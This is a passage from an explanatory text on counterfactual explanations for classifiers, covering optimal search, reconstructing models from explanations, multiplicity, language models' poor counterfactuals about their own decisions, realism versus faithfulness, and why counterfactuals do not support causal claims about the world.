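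Preparing the forest in advance can make the search much faster. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, first convert a forest into a single collection of boxes, each with one class. The nearest counterfactual is then the closest point of the closest box in the other class. After they index the boxes, finding that point takes a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds for a forest of 100 five-level trees. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with depth, so larger forests may be much harder to convert.

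So for linear classifiers and moderately sized tree ensembles, a lender can provide counterfactuals that pass the test even if the applicant knows almost nothing about the model. These tree methods don't carry over directly to neural networks, whose boundaries aren't made up of thresholds on single features. The remark by Günther and colleagues better describes common practice with neural networks.

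A proof of optimality also covers only the inputs that the solver considered. If the lender excludes unrealistic files from the search, the applicant learns that no realistic file closer to hers would get the loan, which is still informative as long as some people have such files. But if the solver may change only one feature at a time, the proof covers very few inputs. The applicant might learn that (1.5, 0.5) is the nearest acceptable input with her exact expenditure or her exact income. That rules out closer inputs on two lines through her file, but doesn't show whether someone who earns 1.4 and spends 0.49 would get the loan. Günther and colleagues prove that explanations of this kind are uninformative for rich classes, since a random person has no chance of being exactly on one of those lines.

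The applicant also needs to be told whether her counterfactual is the nearest one, and under which distance. She can't tell this from the numbers (1.25, 0.25), because an exact solver and a guess could both produce them. Without that information, she can treat the point only as a valid counterfactual.

### Reconstructing a model from its explanations

Companies worry that outsiders could use counterfactuals to copy a model, and researchers have repeatedly done so, even though any finite number of valid counterfactuals can be uninformative. Dissanayake and Dutta study a service that returns a decision for any file and a counterfactual for each refusal. The outsider tries to build a surrogate, a copy that gives the same answers as the original. Dissanayake and Dutta measure success by fidelity, the share of cases on which the two models agree.

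An outsider who knows that the loan rule is linear can recover its whole boundary from one nearest counterfactual. The applicant's nearest counterfactual gives a point on the boundary and the boundary's slope there, which together determine the line income − expenditure = 1. If the outsider knew only that the counterfactual was valid, any line separating it from the applicant's file would fit.

If the outsider submits applications at random, the only difficulty is that accepted ones come without a counterfactual. Dissanayake and Dutta show that if the lender refuses a share *v* of all possible inputs, *n* random queries recover a linear model with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*. If the lender refuses half of all possible inputs, five queries succeed about 97% of the time.

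Curved boundaries take more queries to reconstruct. Suppose the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it. Each nearest counterfactual provides a flat surface that touches the region without cutting into it, and the outsider can enclose the region with these surfaces, much as a polygon can approximate a circle. The average error shrinks roughly in proportion to *n* raised to the power −2/(*d* − 1), where *n* is the number of queries and *d* is the number of features. Doubling the number of queries cuts the error to about a quarter when there are two features, but with 21 features, it takes about a thousand times as many queries just to halve the error.

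Dissanayake and Dutta consider a common type of neural network whose boundary consists of flat pieces, and divide the input space into small cells. One nearest counterfactual in each cell that the boundary crosses would be enough to recover it. They derive a lower bound on the probability of getting a counterfactual in every such cell, and this bound approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. A more convoluted boundary takes more queries to recover because it crosses more cells and fewer inputs have their nearest counterfactual in each one.

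In their experiments, Dissanayake and Dutta give up exactness and train a surrogate network on the answers. Earlier methods treated each counterfactual as an ordinary accepted case. Training tends to leave some space between the boundary and the training cases, so this pushed the surrogate's boundary too far into the refused region. Dissanayake and Dutta instead penalize the surrogate only when it scores a counterfactual below the threshold. After 400 queries, their surrogates agreed with the original networks on about 19 out of 20 test cases across four data sets. The method also worked with counterfactuals that were not the nearest accepted points. On one set of credit data, real accepted cases retrieved as counterfactuals worked about as well as points constructed by search.

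*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to use counterfactuals to copy tree models exactly. The method starts with the whole input space and requests the nearest counterfactual to its centre. Suppose the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on that feature. The method divides the space there and repeats the procedure in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same class, and that part is finished. Once all the parts are finished, the copy provably gives the same answer as the original for every input.

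This procedure requires a service that can find the nearest counterfactual within any region the outsider specifies and correctly report when none exists. It can take a great many queries if the classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Still, in experiments on trees and forests, it reached perfect fidelity with far fewer queries than methods that train a surrogate. Those methods also could not guarantee that their copies were exact.

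The methods that train a surrogate did better with heuristic counterfactuals than with nearest ones. Khouna and colleagues suggest this was because the heuristic ones were more varied and didn't all lie beside the boundary. A training algorithm may learn more from a wider spread of examples, even though a nearest counterfactual is better evidence for strict conclusions.

These results are consistent with the theorem. The exact reconstructions use nearest counterfactuals, which the theorem counts as informative, and they add assumptions about the shape of the boundary. Surrogate training can succeed with merely valid counterfactuals because, of the infinitely many functions that fit the answers, it produces a fairly regular one, and the original model is usually fairly regular too. The outsider is making a reasonable assumption about the model, whereas Günther and colleagues ask what she could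 conclude without it.

The difference between a close surrogate and an exact one matters most for individual cases. Suppose a lender's network refused everyone in a small pocket inside the region where it otherwise accepted applicants. A surrogate that missed the pocket could still have a fidelity of 99%, and an outsider could not detect the error from the answers she had collected. The error would matter little to a competitor copying the model, but the surrogate would wrongly predict acceptance for an applicant inside the pocket.

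Applicants might still want to take that risk. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that people could pool their explanations to estimate their chances before applying. This would help with credit cards, for instance, because each application can lower the applicant's credit score.

### Equally accurate models with different boundaries

Even if an explanation discloses a model's entire boundary, another model trained on the same data could be just as accurate and have a different boundary. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. The two models can also decide the same case differently. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the resulting "crisis of justifiability", a term from Black, Raghavan and Barocas's work on model multiplicity. If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would grant, the applicant may have grounds to question the refusal.

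Two models can also refuse the same applicant but differ in which changes would have led to approval. Suppose all of a lender's past applicants spent exactly a fifth of their income. Their income − expenditure is then 0.8 times their income, which reaches 1 when income reaches 1.25. A model that uses the loan rule and a model that only requires an income of 1.25 would make the same decision about every past applicant, so no test on that data could distinguish them.

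Both models reject the applicant who earns 1 and spends 0.5. If only her income may change, the nearest counterfactual has an income of 1.5 under the first model and 1.25 under the second. Cutting her spending to zero would change the first model's decision but not the second's. The two models differ here because she spends half her income, which no one in the data does.

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which an applicant needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another of equal accuracy. Related experimental evidence includes the differences that Gemou and colleagues found between networks of similar accuracy. According to the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), equally good models also often produce conflicting feature attributions, which are scores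 for how much each feature contributed to an output.

Methods that define a minimal change differently can disagree about a single fixed model, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes. Conflicting explanations are therefore evidence that two models differ only when the method and the distance are the same. If the models then have different *proven* nearest counterfactuals, and there are no ties, their boundaries must differ. Attributions provide weaker evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares them across models that make the same decision, and warns that low agreement does not conclusively show that the models use different causal mechanisms.

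Each explanation is true of the model that produced it. If the applicant's lender uses the first model, she needs an income of 1.5, whatever the second model would require. But she might also read the explanation as showing that people in her position actually become reliable borrowers when they cut their spending. The first model seems to support this claim and the second seems to contradict it, yet both fit the data equally well. Accuracy therefore cannot justify moving from "this model would have accepted you" to a claim about what makes people repay loans. Agreement between the models would not fully justify it either, since both could have learned the same misleading pattern from the same data.

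### Language models asked about their own boundaries

A language model can act as a classifier and then write its own counterfactual explanation. A doctor might ask it whether a patient is at high risk of heart disease and, if it answers yes, what would have led it to answer no. The second answer is only a prediction about the model's behaviour. Asking for it may be more convenient than searching for the boundary, but it leaves the prediction unchecked.

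*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations from seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and how many rooms and floors it had, and whether a patient had heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

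Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers had each model classify all of them, so they knew the model's entire decision boundary and could look up the nearest counterfactual for any input. They then asked the model to change each input enough to change its prediction, and checked the result by submitting the new input in a fresh conversation.

With no further instructions, the models usually produced valid counterfactuals, but far from the nearest ones. OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction every time, but its edits to the input exceeded the minimum by an average of 16% of the greatest possible distance on the income task, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an answer is like telling the loan applicant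 that she would have succeeded with an income of 40. Across all models and tasks, only about 3% of the explanations were nearest counterfactuals.

The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would work, and explained how they would measure it. The models now tended to change too little, and on the income task the average share of valid explanations fell from 97% to 36%. The valid ones were much closer to the minimum than before. Still, only about 15% of all explanations were nearest counterfactuals, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

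Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes. A language model's answer can depend on the wording of the question, so they tested whether the boundary itself was unstable. When they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, its predictions varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91% of its invalid explanations were invalid under every wording. Difficulty with the distance measure couldn't account for the problem either, at least in the stronger models. o3 was right every time it had to pick which of four inputs was closest to a given one.

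More likely, the models weren't trying to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but treated the classifier as a separate system it couldn't consult. Yet when the researchers told it to predict its own response to each candidate, the share of valid explanations on the house-price task rose only from 21% to 23%.

These figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tasks were deliberately small, with two to four features, which should have made the nearest counterfactual easier to find. Other work from the period found similar failures. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested several families of language models and found that the models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. McAleese and Keane (2024), in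 *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, had language models write counterfactuals for a separate text classifier. These counterfactuals read naturally but often failed to change the classifier's output. Established methods that used the classifier's internal calculations to choose which words to replace were effective at changing it.

An unchecked counterfactual from a language model may therefore reveal even less than a valid one, because it may not be in the other class. The doctor can check this by submitting the altered patient record in a new conversation. If the prediction changes, the counterfactual is valid, but she still doesn't know whether a much smaller change would have been enough.

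## Counterfactuals generated by search and counterfactuals taken from data

A search for the nearest accepted input can end at a file that no real applicant would ever submit. The lender could avoid this by showing the refused applicant the file of someone in its records who did get the loan. Sokol and Flach describe these as two lineages of counterfactual. They compare model-driven counterfactuals, the artificial points, to centroids, and data-driven ones, the real cases, to medoids. A centroid is a group's average, which may not match any real member, such as a family with 2.3 children. A medoid is the actual member nearest the middle of the group.

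Sokol and Flach also use "data-driven" for any predictive system that learns from data, as Martens and Provost do in the title of their paper on blocked web pages. In that sense almost every classifier is data-driven, however one explains it. A method that learns a great deal from data can still output artificial points, which makes its counterfactuals model-driven. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, avoid the ambiguity by calling real cases "natural" counterfactuals.

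### Searching the classifier

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a balance between two goals: the changed input *x′* should get the right score, and it should stay close to the original input *x*. They look for the *x′* that minimises

λ(*h*(*x′*) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*),

where *h* and *d* are the score and the distance, as before, *t* is the score to reach, and λ is the weight given to missing the target. The developer solves this for a small λ, raises λ, and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target.

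For the loan rule, let *t* be zero, the score at the boundary, and let *d* be squared Euclidean distance. When λ is 1, the best candidate has an income of 1.17 and an expenditure of 0.33, and its score is about 0.17 below the boundary. The gap shrinks to 0.024 when λ is 10 and to 0.0025 when λ is 100. As λ grows, the candidates approach (1.25, 0.25) from the refused side without reaching it, so the developer must aim for a score slightly above the threshold to get a valid result.

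A search of a neural network usually makes a series of small moves that lower its objective. It can get stuck at a point that no small move improves, even though a better point exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. Restarting makes a good result more likely, but the valid counterfactual it produces may not be the nearest.

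*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the Contrastive Explanation Method, which runs two searches, one for pertinent positives and one for pertinent negatives. The terms come from medicine and criminology. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives because their presence is enough to justify the diagnosis. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives because the diagnosis depends on their absence.

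The method finds a pertinent negative by searching for the smallest addition to the input that changes the class. It finds a pertinent positive by searching for the smallest part of the input that is classified the same way on its own. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. Only the first search produces a counterfactual instance, because the result of the second is still in the original class.

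The searches for pertinent negatives and pertinent positives both need a value that counts as "absent". In images, a black background pixel works well, but income has no obvious equivalent. If zero counts as absent in the loan example, the pertinent negative is an extra 0.5 of income, because adding expenditure can only hurt the application. The pertinent positive is empty, because the lender would refuse an applicant even if every feature were zero.

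Neither search has to produce a realistic input, so Dhurandhar and colleagues can add an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on real digits rebuilds digits well and strange patterns badly, so the search can penalise candidates that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

Other methods search with a generative model, which learns to produce realistic data. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) reviews them. One common approach uses a variational autoencoder, a version of the autoencoder that can also turn new codes into new examples. The search changes the code rather than the pixels, until the decoded image is in the other class and still resembles the original. Methods based on diffusion models add noise to the image and then remove it in steps,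 using the classifier to steer the result towards the other class. Neither approach guarantees a realistic image. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the search can reach codes unlike those the decoder learned from.

### Retrieving a real case

The simplest data-driven method is to find the nearest case that the classifier puts in the other class. Suppose the lender's records contain two accepted applicants, one with an income of 1.6 and an expenditure of 0.4, and the other with an income of 2.0 and an expenditure of 0.8. The first is about 0.61 from the refused applicant's file and the second is about 1.04 from it, so the method returns the first.

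The retrieved case, (1.6, 0.4), is much farther away than (1.25, 0.25), the point that search found at a distance of 0.354. It also lies past the boundary, with a score 0.2 above the threshold. On the straight line between the two files, the lender's answer changes at roughly (1.43, 0.43), but the applicant can't work that out from the retrieved case. She does know that somebody has an income of 1.6 and spends 0.4, whereas nobody in the invented records earns 1.25 and spends 0.25, and it may be that nobody ever will.

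She also learns that no accepted applicant in the records has a file closer to hers, but the lender might accept many closer files that nobody has submitted.

The lender has to check that its classifier accepts the retrieved case. If a loan officer approved that applicant ten years ago, the current classifier might reject the same file. The case would then show that someone with such a file once got a loan, but would not be a counterfactual for this classifier.

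Real cases can be misleading in another way, because a data set may include oddities. *FACE*, by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), looks for a case that is typical of its surroundings and that the applicant could plausibly reach. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a mortgage applicant with few skills who hears that he should double his salary, which may be hard to do without acquiring skills first. Their method looks for a chain of real cases leading from the applicant to an accepted one:

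1. Connect every pair of cases that are close together.
2. Give each connection a length equal to the distance between the cases, multiplied by a penalty that grows as data become scarcer around the midpoint.
3. Delete connections that break conditions the user supplies, such as a change of sex or a drop in age.
4. Mark as possible destinations the cases that the classifier puts in the desired class with enough confidence and that have enough other cases around them.
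5. Find the shortest route from the applicant to any destination.

If the records contained a steady series of applicants between the refused applicant and (2.0, 0.8) but none between her and (1.6, 0.4), the method could return (2.0, 0.8), even though it is farther away. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the route from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of gradually changing zeros.

### Adapting real cases

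Researchers in case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by consulting old ones, have long called the nearest real case of another class the nearest unlike neighbour. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, asked how often such cases make good explanations. They counted a case as good if it differed from the original in at most two features, because longer lists of differences are hard to understand.

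In 20 standard data sets, they compared cases from different classes. In nearly all of the sets, fewer than 1% of these pairs differed in at most two features, and most pairs differed in five or more. Close pairs were rare partly because values had to match exactly, which measured quantities rarely do. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal produced more pairs that differed in at most two features, but they typically remained very rare.

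The shortage is somewhat less severe for an individual applicant than the percentages make it look, because she needs only one good match. If there are a thousand accepted applicants to compare her with, a rate of 1% would give her ten good matches on average. But for most of the data sets the rate rounded to zero.

Keane and Smyth's solution was to reuse the good pairs. Their procedure, summarised in *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), starts by collecting pairs of known cases that are in different classes and differ in at most two features. For a new case, it finds the pair whose first member is most similar to that case. It then builds a counterfactual by taking the second member's values for the features on which the pair differ and keeping the new case's values for the rest. Finally, it checks that the classifier puts the result in the other class.

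We can try this on the loan example by adding an invented refused applicant who earns 1.1 and spends 0.4. She and the accepted applicant at (1.6, 0.4) differ only in income, so they form a good pair. Our original applicant would keep her own expenditure of 0.5 and take the accepted applicant's income of 1.6. The lender would accept the result, (1.6, 0.5), because its score is 0.1 above the threshold.

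In the example, both numbers in that file come from real applicants, but no applicant has both, so the hybrid is an artificial point. This may not matter for income and expenditure, but combining features that depend strongly on each other could produce, say, a 19-year-old with 15 years of work experience.

For high-dimensional data such as images, Poché and colleagues see a choice between real cases, which are plausible but may be far from the input, and generated ones, which change the input less but come from "a model explaining another model". Generated cases are more useful for studying the decision boundary because they can lie closer to it, but a real case is needed to show, for example, that a customer with those features exists.

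### Outside the data manifold

The data manifold is the region of feature space in which real cases occur. A search that ignores it may produce a counterfactual like Sokol and Flach's example, "Had you been 200 years old". This counterfactual can be true of a classifier. If a lender's software accepts any number as an age and its score rises with age, an age of 200 may well be enough for a loan.

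Sokol and Flach add that even a possible input may lie in a region with very few real cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues explain that classifiers tend to be less reliable where they had little training data, especially near the boundary. As a result, an applicant who made the suggested change could get the loan and then be unable to repay it.

Freiesleben explains why searches of image classifiers so often leave the manifold. There are vastly more possible arrangements of pixels than realistic images, but the classifier has to assign every arrangement to one of a few classes. Real images from different classes are also usually far apart. The closest input that the classifier puts in another class is therefore likely to be of a kind absent from the training data, and the classifier's output for it may have little to do with what a person would see.

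People also make adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier, by searching for a small change that alters the output. Wachter and colleagues therefore called an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that the altered images fall slightly outside the space of real ones. They considered it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original input.

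Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples mainly because an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a classifier is always right. We could still alter a picture of a 3 until the classifier called it a 9, but the result would really be a picture of a 9. The classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A less important difference is that a counterfactual, in Freiesleben's strict sense, has to be as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough to work.

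He illustrates the difference with a loan application. An applicant might learn that she would have been approved with a higher salary and one fewer existing loan. Or she might learn that she can get the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does, which the bank is unlikely to check. The second change fools the lender, because nothing about her has improved.

Freiesleben's main criterion is sensible, but it requires knowing the correct class. He accepts that some unrealistic inputs have no correct class. For example, nobody can say whether a 200-year-old would be a good borrower, so that input is off the manifold but not misclassified. The point (1.25, 0.25) is harder to judge, because it is an adversarial example only if an applicant with those values would fail to repay, and searching the lender's classifier can't determine that.

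### Counterfactuals without support in the training data

A classifier may also have small regions of input space where none of its training data support its output. A random forest, for example, might accept applicants in one such region because of how its trees happen to overlap. A search for the nearest accepted input could easily return a point in that region.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested how common this is. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. For each test case, they drew random points from a surrounding ball that reached the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. They grouped the points that the classifier put in that class into connected clusters, then widened the area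 to see whether each cluster eventually joined a training case.

Across four data sets, mostly with forests of 200 trees, the share of test cases with at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby ranged from 29% to 81%. The pockets of unjustified points could be very small, however. On average, these points made up only 0.05% of the nearby counterfactual points in a data set of iris flowers, but nearly 27% in one on criminal reoffending.

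Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of nearby counterfactual points were unjustified. Although the methods had no means of detecting the unjustified pockets, between 63% and 100% of the resulting explanations were justified, depending on the method and the data.

Testing whether a counterfactual is justified can reveal isolated pockets, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have the file the counterfactual describes. Under the loan rule, all accepted files form a single connected region, so one accepted applicant who repaid would justify every counterfactual in it, including an income of 40, or an income of 1,001 with an expenditure of 1,000. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which also has a straight boundary, cannot have unjustified counterfactuals.

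### Faithful to the model or realistic?

Requiring every counterfactual to look real may hide what is wrong with the classifier. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) used three search methods to turn a handwritten 9 into an image that a simple neural network would classify as a 7. The network classified all three results as 7s with high confidence. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, which came from a search with a generative model, looked much more like a 7.

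All three are valid, so each is a true statement about the network's output. But the third's realism came from the generative model, and a person who saw only that one would probably conclude that the network recognises sevens much as people do, although the first two suggest that it doesn't.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore call a counterfactual plausible if it looks like a draw from the real members of the target class, and faithful if it looks like a draw from what the classifier has learned about that class. To generate samples of what the classifier has learned, they start with random inputs and repeatedly nudge them, with some added noise, towards a higher score for the class. They then measure faithfulness by the counterfactual's average distance from these samples, and plausibility by its average distance from real cases.

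Their own method, ECCCo, looks for faithful counterfactuals first. It adds two penalties to the usual search, one for inputs that score low for the target class and one for inputs the classifier is uncertain about. They compared it with other methods on eight data sets. The table gives the results for California housing data; lower numbers are better. The first classifier is a set of ordinary neural networks, and the second is a set of networks that also learned to generate realistic inputs.

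| Classifier | Search method | Distance from what the model learned | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | Search with a generative model | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks that also generate | Plain search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Networks that also generate | Search with a generative model | 1.39 | 0.59 |
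| Networks that also generate | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, the most faithful counterfactuals were the least realistic, less realistic even than those from plain search. For the other networks, faithful counterfactuals were largely realistic too. The generative search produced realistic counterfactuals for both classifiers, so someone who saw only those would have had little reason to think that one had learned to represent the data far better than the other.

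The measure of faithfulness is more debatable than the result. A classifier learns to tell classes apart, and it may not have learned what each class looks like. Under the loan rule, a higher income always means a higher score, so adjusting inputs to raise the score would increase income without limit and yield no typical accepted applicant to compare with. Altmeyer and colleagues ran into a version of this problem, since ECCCo sometimes overshot when they didn't restrain it.

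*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) changes the classifier instead of the search, by generating counterfactuals while a network is still learning. When a finished counterfactual differs too much from real members of its target class, training pushes the network's score for it down and its scores for the real cases up. Training also uses unfinished counterfactuals, from earlier in each search, as adversarial examples that the network must learn to resist. In experiments, the resulting networks' counterfactuals were up to 90% less implausible, and the networks were harder to fool.

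The method can also protect features that people can't change. If age is protected, training tilts the boundary so that the network depends less on age and more on features such as debt. With protected features held fixed, valid counterfactuals required 19% smaller changes on average. The method avoids the conflict between realism and faithfulness, because realistic counterfactuals become accurate descriptions of what the network has learned. But it does so by changing the decision boundary, so the lender may accept different people.

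### Why a realistic counterfactual can still be causally wrong

Realism in a counterfactual is easily mistaken for causal knowledge. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues mention that others have linked the two, on the grounds that plausible counterfactuals respect causal relationships. Causal relationships do produce patterns in data. If higher incomes lead to higher spending, people with high incomes will tend to spend more, and a method that avoids rare combinations will tend to change income and spending together.

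But data of this kind show which values occur together, not which values produce which. Two different causal models of the loan applicants make this clear:

- *Income drives spending.* Income = *A*, and expenditure = 0.2 × income + *B*.
- *Spending drives income.* Expenditure = *C*, and income = 0.2 × expenditure + *D*.

The first model is the one from the start. The second might hold among people who take on extra shifts when their bills go up. Let all four background factors be normally distributed with mean zero, and let the two factors in each model be independent. *A* and *C* have variance 1, while *B* and *D* have variance 0.96.

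In both models, income and expenditure then have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. For normally distributed variables, these numbers determine the whole joint distribution. The two models therefore produce the same distribution of applicants, and no amount of data on income and expenditure could distinguish them. A density estimate, a generative model or a search for the nearest real case would lead to the same explanations under both models.

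To work out what would happen if the applicant made each change, we can keep her background factors fixed. Her factor for spending in the first model (*B*) is still 0.3, and her factor for income in the second (*D*) is 0.9.

| Change she makes | File in the explanation | If income drives spending | If spending drives income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income to 1.5 | (1.5, 0.5), granted | (1.5, 0.6), refused | (1.5, 0.5), granted |
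| Raise income to 1.6, as in the retrieved case | (1.6, 0.4), granted | (1.6, 0.62), refused | (1.6, 0.5), granted |
| Cut spending to 0 | (1, 0), granted | (1, 0), granted | (0.9, 0), refused |

Earning more works only in the second world, and cutting spending to zero works only in the first. Yet each file in the second column is equally common in both worlds.

The retrieved case is an actual customer, so no counterfactual could be more realistic. Yet in neither world would the applicant end up with his file by raising her income to match his, because his file also reflects his own circumstances, which differ from hers. In the first world, for example, his spending of 0.4 reflects a background factor of only 0.08, perhaps because he has no children.

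She could still reach any of these files by controlling both features. If she earned 1.5 and deliberately kept her spending at 0.5, she would get the loan in either world. In the first world, however, "earn 0.5 more" would leave out that she also had to control her spending.

A causally correct counterfactual also doesn't have to be realistic. In the earlier example, an expensive city raises both pay and bills, so people with high pay and low bills are rare. But if pay itself has no effect on bills, someone in a small town who got a large raise would become one of them, because her bills would stay low. A method that avoids rare combinations would steer away from this causally correct counterfactual.

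A path of real cases doesn't solve the problem either. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes the idea behind *FACE* as the hypothesis that a counterfactual is actionable if such a path leads to it. The path shows that somebody exists at every step, but these are different people, and none of them need ever have moved from one step to the next. A bank has customers of every age between 40 and 50, so the data provide an unbroken path from 50 down to 40. Only the condition that someone wrote in by hand prevents the advice "be ten years younger". Poyiadzi and colleagues call such domain knowledge essential for a useful counterfactual.

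Sometimes this knowledge is so familiar that it seems to come from the cases themselves. Keane and Smyth imagine an app that tells a man he is over the alcohol limit for driving after drinking six units in an hour on an empty stomach. It also shows him someone just like him who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit. In their view, he learns more about the causal dependencies from this comparison and can conclude that waiting half an hour might be enough. This is reasonable, but it depends on his knowing that the body removes alcohol over time. The two cases show only that two men drank at different speeds and had different results.

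Some researchers now add causal constraints to their searches for realistic counterfactuals. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) use a variational autoencoder and penalize counterfactuals in regions with little data. They found that realism was not enough, so they added two kinds of constraints. Experts supply the "hard" constraints, while the "soft" ones come from an algorithm that tests which features remain related after accounting for others and builds a causal diagram from the results. On four public data sets, the method met the feasibility constraints and performed about as well as the best existing methods on several measures.

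The soft constraints capture less causal information than the diagram suggests. The algorithm can determine the direction of an arrow only in some cases. Given only income and expenditure, it would find that the two are related but would have no further test to determine the direction. The penalty that Markou and colleagues describe encourages connected features to vary together and unconnected ones not to. Varying together is symmetrical, so the penalty would treat the two models of the loan applicants alike even if the algorithm had found a direction. Methods that start from a full causal model avoid this difficulty, but they need someone to supply the model.

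The hard constraints contain information that isn't in the data, but that information isn't always causal. One constraint requires that if a person's level of education goes up, their age must go up too. This is sensible because degrees take years to complete, but reading the constraint causally would wrongly imply that education causes aging.

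## What causes the output and what causes the outcome

Sokol and Flach give their warning against causal readings in a single sentence, without much argument. But the case for it is easy to construct:

1. Someone computes the explanation by querying the classifier at a changed input.
2. A query changes nothing outside the classifier.
3. Training fits a classifier to associations, which may run from effect to cause or come from a common cause.
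4. The explanation therefore gives no grounds for a claim about what would happen in the world.

The first premise holds for nearly every method described so far. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) calls the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation "a non-causal approach" because it includes no model of the causal mechanisms. Even a lender that retrieves a real case must run it through its current classifier. The second premise is hard to dispute, since the applicant's pay stays the same when an analyst enters 1.5 in a copy of her file.

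The third premise matters most. According to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a classifier learns how probable each response is given the inputs. This is knowledge of which values occur together, the lowest level in Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose a classifier diagnoses flu partly from fever. Lowering the temperature in a patient's record may change the diagnosis, but bringing down the fever with paracetamol doesn't cure flu, because the flu causes the fever. A classifier might also use stained fingers to predict lung cancer. Smoking causes both, so washing off the stains would change the prediction but not the risk of cancer.

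The third premise says only that associations *may* arise in these ways, so the conclusion is that the explanation alone doesn't justify a causal claim about the world, even if that claim is true. A lender's classifier may rely on things that really do make people repay, but the explanation can't show this by itself. The conclusion leaves open whether the explanation identifies what causes the classifier's output.

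### Changing an input is an intervention

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that counterfactual explanations are causal in what they call a narrow sense. They define such an explanation as a minimal set of inputs that causally drives a decision. This kind of causation is easier to establish than causation in nature, because an analyst can change a program's input and see whether the decision changes. They add that an explanation of this kind need not reveal anything about causes outside the system, such as the process that generated the data.

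They also distinguish predictions from decisions. A lender might accept someone who is fairly likely to default if the interest rate is high enough, so a refusal is not the same as a prediction of default. A change can affect the score without affecting the decision. If an analyst raises our applicant's income entry from 1 to 1.3, her score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the lender still refuses her. Whether she would have repaid the loan is a separate question.

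Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the distinction precise by giving each feature two variables. One is the true feature, such as the applicant's actual income. The other is the input, the number that goes into the program. The two normally match, but an analyst can change the input without changing the true feature. They say that the analyst can calculate the effect of this change on the output knowing only that the inputs cause the output, without knowing how the true features affect one another.

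The distinction between what causes the output and what causes the outcome was drawn to settle a dispute about Shapley values, a common kind of feature attribution. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when one feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. Calculating it requires an output for cases where some features are still unknown. To get that output, one can average either over people who share the known values or over everyone.

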